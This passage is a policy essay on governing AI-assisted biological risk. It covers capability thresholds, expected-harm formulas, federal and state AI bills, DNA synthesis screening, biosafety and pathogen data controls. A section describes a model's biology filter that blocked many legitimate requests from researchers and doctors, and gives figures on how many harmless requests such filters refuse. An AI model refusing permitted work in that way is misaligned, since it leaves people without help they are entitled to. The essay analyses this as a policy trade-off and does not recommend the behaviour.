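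The response is harder to carry out for downloadable tools than for general-purpose models. A general-purpose model's developer can add a filter the same day the model crosses a threshold, but by the time a downloadable tool crosses one, copies are already on other people's computers, and its developer may be a university group with no security staff. An if-then rule for open tools therefore has to trigger before release, based on the training data or early tests, or rely on a response outside the tool, such as checks on DNA orders. Either way, the threshold has to leave a larger margin than one for a model that a company can control.

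### A common threshold based on expected harm

Another weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, proposes a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter thresholds, but an outside auditor could check every company against the same minimum.

For misuse they start from expected harm. They divide the danger into pathways, meaning different kinds of attacker and attack, and calculate how much harm AI adds to each:

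Added harm = Σ (N × P × H with AI − N × P × H without AI)

Σ means adding the results for all the pathways, and N, P and H again stand for attempts, chance of success and harm. The total is then multiplied by a factor for access. This factor equals 1 if anyone can use the model through its developer. It is lower if only vetted customers can use it, and can be higher if the model is downloadable.

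In their cyber example, Anterola and colleagues have the inputs the formula needs, though these are their own rough estimates for attacks and success rates. They calculate that a company would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm from a leading model below $1 billion a year, which implies roughly $67 billion a year with public access. Laws in California and New York treat $1 billion of damage as one definition of a catastrophe, although they refer to single incidents instead of annual totals. Anterola and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, but an auditor could at least ask whether a company's customer checks reduce access to anywhere near 1.5%.

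A model would reach the lowest step of their proposed cyber threshold if it completed a simulated attack from start to finish at a rate clearly above zero, with a fixed computing budget. They don't use the dollar estimate as the trigger. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so they regard the first successes as a real change in ability. Choosing a particular percentage instead would require a justification for that number. The measured rate is still uncertain, since a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They would therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and report the result as a range.

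Biology lacks the inputs for both parts of this method. N is missing because too few people have attempted biological attacks to provide a starting rate, whereas the United States alone receives hundreds of thousands of cybercrime complaints a year. H is missing because a typical attempt might harm nobody and a rare one might kill millions, so the average depends almost entirely on events that have never happened. There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated attack, because the laboratory stages are physical and researchers have to use harmless stand-ins.

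Righetti did put numbers into a similar formula, but the range for the annual chance of an epidemic was so wide that a regulator who set a limit of 1% could not have told whether the model exceeded it. Anterola and colleagues were probably right to stop before producing a number that companies would have to obey. Their formula is still useful for deciding what to study. Repeated trials would narrow the estimate by providing better evidence about P, but if N and H stayed this uncertain, even a perfect trial would not support a threshold in expected deaths.

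A common minimum standard would also need someone to enforce it. Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for missing a standard that all companies share. That gives companies a reason to promise less. Members of Congress have proposed federal evaluations with more force, but none of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

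### Acting too late and acting too early

Because the tests are ambiguous, anyone who applies an if-then rule will sometimes act at the wrong time. A simple calculation shows which mistake to prefer. Let p be the chance that a model really is dangerous, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards if it isn't. Acting now has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

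p > C / (C + L)

If failing to act on a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a safe one, the company should act once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. If it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10%. An epidemic would be far worse than annoying some customers, so it makes sense to act long before the evidence is conclusive, as all three companies did in 2025.

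They may well have acted early. The Active Site trial found no significant overall advantage for novices who used models of that generation, though it could have missed a moderate one. The case for precaution depends on C being small, not on having been right about those models, since nobody knew the trial's result at the time. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows that C can be large for the people who bear it.

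When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it routed almost all biology requests to a less capable model. This was a minor inconvenience for most customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that any safeguard, in biology or another field, was triggered in under 5% of sessions. But a biologist, a doctor or a student asking about a blood test got the weaker model nearly every time.

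Anthropic narrowed the filter on 7 August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing. Staff had rewritten the rules that the filter learns from, asked a range of experts to comment, and retrained it to recognise harmless requests in more detail. If the new filter stops dangerous requests as well as the old one did, at least 85% of the original blocks gave no protection. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through.

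A filter blocks many harmless requests for each dangerous one because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose people send a million biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the filter blocks 950,000 (illustrative figures). If an improved filter blocked 85% fewer, it would still block 142,500. Even if it caught all ten dangerous requests, it would block more than 14,000 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Most blocked requests would still be harmless after any realistic improvement to the filter.

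Anthropic chose this deliberately. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, leaving programmers and lawyers without access as well. A crude early response let the company release the model sooner and correct the error within two months. The opposite error would have been harder to correct. If a model had given an attacker serious help, a better filter in August could not have undone it, and an open-weight model would have had no filter to adjust.

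But researchers don't get back the time they lose before a restriction is lifted, and the August change left the most harmful blocks in place. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology and drug development. A more capable model could do the most good in these fields. Rewriting the filter's rules separated blood tests from weapons work, but it won't separate vaccine research from weapons research, because the same research can lead to either. If better models would speed up the search for treatments, the C in the calculation includes the harm to patients who get those treatments later, and it grows for as long as the restriction lasts.

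Checking the person instead of the question is one way to reduce that problem. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for Mythos, the less restricted version. Researchers have to apply and wait, and a dishonest applicant might still get through. But verification lets the company keep a strict filter for everyone else without imposing it on people whose work it has checked.

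## How can a law be written so that it can be updated?

Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter within two months because its own staff wrote the rules. Legislators can rarely correct a statute that fast, so they have to decide in advance who may change it and how. They can ban a purpose without specifying the technology, let an agency change the numbers in the law, schedule a review or an end date, or make developers write the detailed rules. Most of the recent laws and bills on AI combine several of these methods.

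### Banning a purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, without listing organisms or techniques. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous pathogen to test a vaccine, but not to fill a weapon. The ban applies to an agent whatever its "origin or method of production".

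Genetic engineering barely existed when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, but the treaty's wording has covered it without an amendment. Members review the treaty about every five years, and in 2006 they agreed that Article I applies to "all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences" and in other relevant fields. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen as a weapon, making the pathogen would be illegal under the original text.

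The AI model itself is not an agent or a toxin, and its developer normally has a peaceful purpose. The treaty bans what a malicious user might do with the model, but it sets no standard for how carefully the developer must guard against that user.

A ban on a purpose also works only if somebody can find out what the purpose is. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it, as Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. The convention's wording still covered such a programme, but nobody had the right to inspect. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance, but he did not explain how it would work.

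The convention also has no agreed process for reviewing new science between conferences. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification and scientific review on the agenda. The group failed to agree on a scientific advisory body in December 2024. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Its final deadline is the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

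The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar purpose test but adds lists of chemicals, inspectors and a scientific advisory board. The lists determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Members first changed the lists in 2019, a year after an attack in England with a nerve agent that was not listed. Using the agent as a weapon was already illegal under the purpose test, which covers whatever the lists miss. This arrangement would be difficult to copy for biology. Pathogens can be grown from tiny samples and many legitimate laboratories hold them, so inspectors learn less from knowing how much somebody has.

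### Letting an agency change the numbers

A compute threshold goes out of date much sooner than a law's purpose. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission is supposed to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts on its own after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three, whereas the AI Act itself took more than three years to pass.

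Either the Parliament or the Council can revoke this power at any time. It lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and how many people use it. Independent scientists on an official panel can alert the Commission to such a model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose the risks the threshold is meant to catch. These exceptions make an outdated number less harmful, though each requires someone to examine a particular model.

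Guidance is even easier to change. In April 2025 the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 operations. After a consultation, it raised the figure to 10^23 in July, without needing a vote by legislators. The July guidelines did not change the more important threshold of 10^25. Guidance isn't binding, however, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

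Changing a rule's threshold doesn't help if the rule covers the wrong kind of system. This part of the AI Act applies only to general-purpose models, so covering a specialised DNA model would require new legislation, however low the Commission set the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act, the main American bill with adjustable thresholds, has the same limit and adds another. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department could raise that figure by regulation but not lower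 it.

The official would have to set the threshold so that it covered developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations in July 2028 could do what took 10^26 when the sponsors introduced the bill. The official could recognise the problem at a scheduled review but have no power to correct it.

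Allowing only increases has some advantages. A small company can be sure that an official will not suddenly bring it under the law, and only elected representatives can decide to regulate more people. The bill also gives companies at least 180 days' notice of any change. The restriction protects developers from an overly cautious agency, but it also prevents the agency from lowering a threshold that has become too high.

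American drafters have another reason to spell out an agency's powers. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that stretched an old phrase to cover a new kind of AI system would now be more likely to lose in court. An express power to amend a threshold is safer, as long as the statute clearly states the limits of that power.

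### Reviews and expiry dates

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires an annual review of some of its definitions. The state's Department of Technology has to consider whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still reflect the technology, and recommend any changes, which only the legislature can adopt. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

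This keeps elected politicians responsible for the scope of the law, but they can leave a good recommendation unread. The annual review also covers only the definitions. In November 2026, before the first review was due, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for much greater powers, including emergency shutdown orders and authority to limit AI's role in building its own successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe the report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), and note that the incoming governor promised to work on it with legislators from January. If they act quickly, California's largest update will have come from political alarm rather than the annual review.

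A sunset clause is stricter, because the law ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. That forces them to look at it again and removes bad rules that nobody would otherwise bother to repeal, but it can also remove good ones. The American programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. A single senator's objection prevented quick passage in the Senate, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants.

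Repeated renewals add to this risk. If a law comes up for renewal every three years and has, say, an 80% chance of being renewed each time, it has about a 51% chance of surviving three renewals. A biosecurity rule may be especially vulnerable because when it works, nothing happens, so legislators have little evidence to cite in its defense.

Expiry dates make more sense for powers that a government might abuse. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would end after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a fresh finding. These limits suit a fault that a company can repair, such as a broken filter. If the danger came from what the model knew, it would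 remain when the order expired, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding about four times a year to keep the model suspended.

A federal ban on state laws can also have a time limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years. If the federal system had failed, the states could have acted again after that. The July bill barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered, and its summary mentioned no end date. Trahan's November revision instead makes federal law a minimum that states can exceed. This lets a state correct an outdated federal rule without waiting for Congress, but it also means that requirements can differ from state to state.

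### Making developers write the rules

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do about it. The law doesn't specify which biological abilities are too dangerous. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and if they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

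New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is structured much like California's law. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The legislature's original version also banned the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which would have given the state its own standard to enforce. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's.

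These laws move much of the forecasting from the legislature to the developer. The company has to anticipate whether the next danger will come from better troubleshooting, better design or AI agents that run laboratory equipment, then describe a threshold and prepare the safeguards in time. This is sensible because the company can test early versions of its models months before anyone else knows about them, and it can rewrite a threshold in days.

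The company also has the most to lose from a strict threshold. SB 53 requires companies to do what they have promised, but leaves them a lot of freedom over what to promise. The law was already in force when Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026, but it would not have prevented the change as long as the company published the new text and its reasons.

The definition of catastrophic risk also brings forecasting into the law. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require the risk to be "foreseeable and material". After an accident, lawyers would probably argue about what the developer should have predicted, and its internal forecasts would be evidence. A developer might therefore avoid commissioning forecasts that could embarrass it. The duty to assess risks makes this less tempting, because a developer that hadn't assessed them would have a poor defence.

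The two texts handle baselines better. They exclude information that people could already get in a similar form from public sources, but other general-purpose models don't count as public sources. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model, or one anybody can download, would have given it too. Without that condition, each new model could lower the standard for the next.

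The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers less freedom. It requires developers of the most capable models to consider chemical and biological risks and to define measurable risk tiers with safeguards for each. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

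Unlike either state law, the code also requires a company to estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company has to explain its assumptions. These would be some of the most useful forecasts in the field, because they come from people who know what is being trained. However, companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only when that helps to manage the risk. The AI Office could compare each forecast with what happened, but outsiders mostly could not.

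### The American bills of 2026

Four federal bills would divide the work in different ways. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741) covers companies that make DNA to order, and the other three cover developers of the most advanced AI models.

| Bill | Main requirement | How it could adapt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.3741 | DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | Commerce Department writes the detailed rules | Before the Senate |
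| FRONTIER Act | Developers follow their own published frameworks | Yearly review of minimum requirements; outside verifiers update their methods | Revised in November, without its Republican co-sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Developers get approval before releasing an advanced model | A fresh decision on each model | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Models meet government safety standards | Government testers revise standards and set limits | Discussion draft |

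How easily S.3741 could be updated depends largely on how much detail Congress puts in the statute. If the statute defined a dangerous order by its similarity to known sequences, Congress would have to amend it before officials could adopt a better test. If it required suppliers to screen for dangerous orders and left the method to regulation, the Commerce Department could add checks on what a sequence does once those checks became reliable.

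The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess them. To get a licence, a verifier would have to explain how its benchmarks and methods would keep pace with the technology. The July text requires the government to revoke the licence if technological change makes those methods obsolete. A verifier that kept using a saturated biology test could therefore lose its licence without Congress having to know which tests were saturated.

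However, the verifiers would have the hard task of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of a major outbreak vary so widely that two honest verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a developer would want to hire the more lenient one.

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require government approval for each model release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Because a licensing authority examines each model, it can respond to an ability that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law. It could also delay a useful model for months over a vague worry, and its decision might come too late if the developer was already using the model internally.

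Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, internal or external. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

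But Hashim and colleagues identify delay as the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. The government needs some of that time to hire testers and write standards. Until then, it could order a model stopped but would have few written rules about when to do so.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability adapts well because courts can apply it to harms that legislators did not foresee. This rule may do less for biological misuse, where the usual fear is that a model will do what a malicious user asks. Liability also relies on compensation after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

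None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by the count in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still be short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and far short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto. The bills will therefore need Republican votes, but of the three AI bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican among its sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy. Lau and colleagues also report that Democrats have not settled on an approach, and that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work.

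### Experts with discretion

All the flexible methods give somebody discretion, and most people who understand advanced AI well enough to exercise that discretion work for AI companies or hope to. An agency that relies on their advice may gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable. A verifier that depends on fees from the company it assesses has a more direct conflict of interest. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' products.

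Some provisions of the FRONTIER Act seem meant to prevent this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, and Congress's audit office would report on them every year. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. These precautions are reasonable, but the threat of losing a licence works only if someone notices the failure, and in biology the first clear sign could be a disaster.

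Fixed rules are less exposed to this kind of influence once Congress has passed them, because there is less to negotiate. They are also more predictable for companies. A developer that spends a year training a model would reasonably want to know at the start which rules will apply at the end. That is harder to know when rules are updated more often or when a standard's meaning depends on the official in charge.

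The opposite failure is an agency that has the power to update a rule and never uses it. Officials may lack staff, fear a lawsuit or have more urgent work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the new office's many tasks, including licensing verifiers, writing several sets of regulations, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Three of the regulations would be due within 180 days. The White House replaced a single policy on DNA synthesis 15 months after its own deadline.

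Requiring officials to decide whether to update a rule is therefore more useful than only giving them the power to update it. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to change the compute threshold "when necessary", but sets no date by which it must consider whether a change is needed. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the decision with its reasons, even if nothing changed. Critics could then challenge those reasons. But the decision would cover only whether to raise the thresholds, so an official who thought they were already too high would have no formal occasion to explain why.

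## Which protections do not depend on an accurate forecast?

A law that officials can update protects people only if somebody notices in time that it needs updating. Other protections would be useful whether AI starts giving dangerous help with biology next year, in 2040 or never. All of them depend on some assumptions about the future, but most depend on them much less than a capability threshold does.

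### Choosing without a prediction

Policy analysts call uncertainty "deep" when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or what their own actions would lead to. Biological risk fits this definition because even the middle half of forecasters' estimates for a major human-caused outbreak spanned a factor of 200.

Governments usually make their best prediction and choose the policy that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts with a plan instead. Analysts test the plan on a computer against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change it so that it fails in fewer of them.

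RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's long-range plan failed, costing at least 20% more than expected, in nearly 120 of 200 possible futures. The failures occurred when three changes came together: less rain, less of it reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Adding what was in effect an if-then rule to this otherwise reasonable plan cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency would keep the same first steps, but check every five years and correct course if the projected shortfall passed a set limit.

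A second case is closer to biosecurity because it concerned rare, deliberate attacks. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and how much a future Congress would pay to people without insurance. Two government bodies had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts could show, without predicting the next attack, that it would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about Congress.

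These are success stories told by the method's own developers, and somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test. But a simple version of the reasoning needs no computer. Suppose a measure costs C a year, brings ordinary benefits B, such as fewer accidents or less natural disease, and would prevent damage D in a human-caused outbreak. It is worth having if the yearly chance p of such an outbreak satisfies

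p > (C − B) / D

As an illustration, if C is $100 million, D is $50 billion and there are no ordinary benefits, p has to exceed 0.2% for the measure to be worth buying. That is close to the middle of the forecasters' estimates, so they would disagree about whether to buy it. With ordinary benefits of $90 million, p has to exceed only 0.02%. If the ordinary benefits cover the whole cost, the measure is worth buying even for someone who thinks the danger will never arrive.

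### Checking orders for DNA

Turning a digital design into something physical usually requires DNA, whichever AI model helped with the design. Synthesis screening takes place when a supplier receives an order for that DNA. The supplier compares the order with known sequences of concern, and also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If either check raises a doubt, staff can investigate and refuse the order.

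American guidance first recommended both checks in 2010, as a voluntary practice. Edward You, who worked on the guidance for the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the drafters did much more to identify what customers were ordering than to establish their intentions. Many large suppliers screen through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have long estimated that they hold about 80% of world capacity.

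The new American policy will require screening of DNA orders from federally funded researchers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that the policy also covers benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. Screening remains voluntary for other American buyers unless Congress passes a bill such as S.3741. Hopkins describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects the American market to have influence abroad, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States will have a reason to screen.

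Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Even if the industry met the first target, nearly a fifth of suppliers might not be doing both checks.

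Screening depends on people continuing to buy DNA from a manageable number of companies, which benchtop machines make less certain. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned that the policy covers only new machines and encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones without requiring it. Screening could also fail if the software misses a new design or NIST runs short of money. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding is secure. Experts estimated that closed models and screening together would remove most of the risk AI adds, but their estimate doesn't show what screening would achieve alone.

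### Preventing accidents

Biosafety is the management of accidents and other unintended harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, argues that policy on AI and biology has focused on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents.

GovAI's argument starts with the laboratory accidents that already happen regularly, in legitimate research and in weapons programmes. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military facility killed more than 60 people nearby. GovAI adds that AI is increasing both what people can do in biology and how many of them try it, which may raise the total number of accidents. It also notes that AI may bring in more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories, who mean no harm but work partly or wholly outside normal safety rules.

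The number of serious accidents can grow quickly even if existing laboratories remain as careful as they are now. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, so the expected number is ten. If AI brings in another 1,000 laboratories whose staff have less training, each with a 3% chance, the expected number rises to 40.

GovAI has four priorities. Users would need a biosafety certificate to access AI models with high-risk biological abilities. A central registry would record accidents and near misses in work that uses AI. Insurers, funders and investors would consider safety standards before backing a laboratory. Automated laboratories would have containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop until someone reviews it.

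The last three would be useful even if AI stopped improving. The certificate, however, requires someone to decide which models are risky enough to need one, which brings back all the difficulties of capability thresholds. The registry could eventually help forecasters too, since it would count real events in a field where little has been counted.

Evidence that biosafety rules work is thin. *Catching bugs*, a study by the think tank IAPS of the American select agent programme, found that officials had suspended or revoked at least ten licences since the early 2000s, and took this as a sign that the programme makes risky behaviour less common. That is plausible, but the number of licences suspended or revoked doesn't show how many accidents the programme prevented. Rules also have least effect on the gray zone laboratories that worry GovAI most, and a registry will miss accidents that people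 are afraid to report. GovAI presents biosafety as a foundation for other defences and doesn't expect it to stop a determined attacker.

### Catching outbreaks and limiting the harm

Detection, medicines and clean air reduce the harm from an outbreak after it has begun, so they work in much the same way whether the cause was AI, an accident or nature. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes them a large part of its strategy. It argues that attackers will have less reason to try if they expect a country to detect an outbreak early, trace its source and recover quickly. This won't deter someone who doesn't care whether an attack succeeds, but the same measures would still limit the damage.

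The Belfer Center wants a national detection system that monitors wastewater and sequences all the genetic material in a sample. Most medical tests look for one known pathogen, but sequencing everything can also detect one nobody has seen before. RAND has recommended reading 145 billion short stretches of genetic code a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

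For treatment, the Belfer Center proposes prototype vaccines for families of viruses that could cause epidemics, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. Major hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready. Some of this work has begun. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* describes a Department of Defense programme that uses AI to build a library of candidate drugs before anyone knows which threat they will be needed for.

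Indoor air protection needs even less advance knowledge, because ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light act on airborne germs even if no one has identified them. RAND recommends having enough equipment to clean the air in all vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it 2.5 times an hour. The American government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease*.

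Each of these protections still relies on an assumption. Clean air does nothing against a disease that doesn't spread through the air. Prototype vaccines help most if the next threat resembles a family that scientists have prepared for, and an early warning is useless if officials hesitate to act on it. The most likely failure is probably neglect, because governments lose interest between outbreaks. To counter this, the Belfer Center proposes a multi-year trust fund for monitoring that would release emergency money automatically.

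### Restricting the most sensitive data

Controls on data act earliest, before anyone has trained a biological AI tool. More than 100 researchers endorsed a call for such controls after a conference in 2025 (*Biological data governance in an age of AI*). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of access. The lowest would hold the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. Higher tiers would require registration, then proof of identity, then approval for each use. In the top two, researchers would send their software to a secure computing centre and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records, though not to train large AI models.

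The rules would cover only new data, and they would apply to private as well as publicly funded scientists. An independent board would write them, and scientists would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because American scientists have waited months for access to genetic data under existing privacy rules, with little chance to challenge a refusal.

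Some evidence suggests that data controls could work. The developers of Evo 2 left certain viruses out of its training data, and the model then performed poorly on tasks involving related viruses. But one developer leaving data out achieves little if everyone else can freely obtain the same data. Restricting access to data is the kind of reversible decision that Collingridge recommended, because a board can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall data after publication.

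This group of measures depends more on a prediction than the other three. It assumes that a model needs closely related data to learn a dangerous ability. If future models could learn the same ability from ordinary data, the tiers would restrict the wrong information. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the scheme. The scheme would also fail if other countries published what the United States restricted.

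Researchers' most concrete objection comes from COVID-19. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that scientists shared the virus's genome openly on 10 January 2020. Vaccine designers were using the genome and early laboratory studies before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research might have fallen into the restricted tiers. The proposal has an exception for outbreaks, but a panel would have had to grant it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An exception that started automatically would avoid the delay but would leave some sensitive data open.

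Much of the burden would fall on virologists, and not all of them are convinced that it is necessary. Many of those interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were sceptical about both the near-term risks and the near-term benefits of AI in their field, though they expected their views to change. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the worst case is worth preventing "even if we're unsure exactly when it might happen".

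### If the danger never comes

Critics of broad precautions say such measures burden a great deal of useful research to stop a few people who may never appear. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* warns that excessive regulation could slow American medicine, and *From capability uplift to capability governance* adds that it could slow the tools doctors need in an outbreak. In the formula, B can be negative. A restriction that delayed a vaccine would do harm even if no attack happened, so the chance of an attack would have to be higher to justify it.

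Supporters reply that several of these measures would pay for themselves by reducing natural disease, but that is a good argument for only some of them.

| Measure | Benefit without any attack | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Very little | Suppliers, their customers and safety staff |
| Biosafety | Fewer laboratory accidents | Laboratories and their funders |
| Detection and medicines | Faster response to natural outbreaks | Taxpayers |
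| Clean indoor air | Possibly fewer everyday infections | Building owners and taxpayers |
| Data controls | Better-organised data, but possible delays | Researchers and their funders |

The evidence is strongest for vaccines. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) evaluated a programme that would create enough manufacturing capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, at a cost of $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. The programme's expected benefits exceeded its costs by hundreds of billions of dollars. The calculation uses four centuries of records of natural epidemics, so it requires no view about AI,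 though it assumes that the past is a fair guide to how often pandemics will occur.

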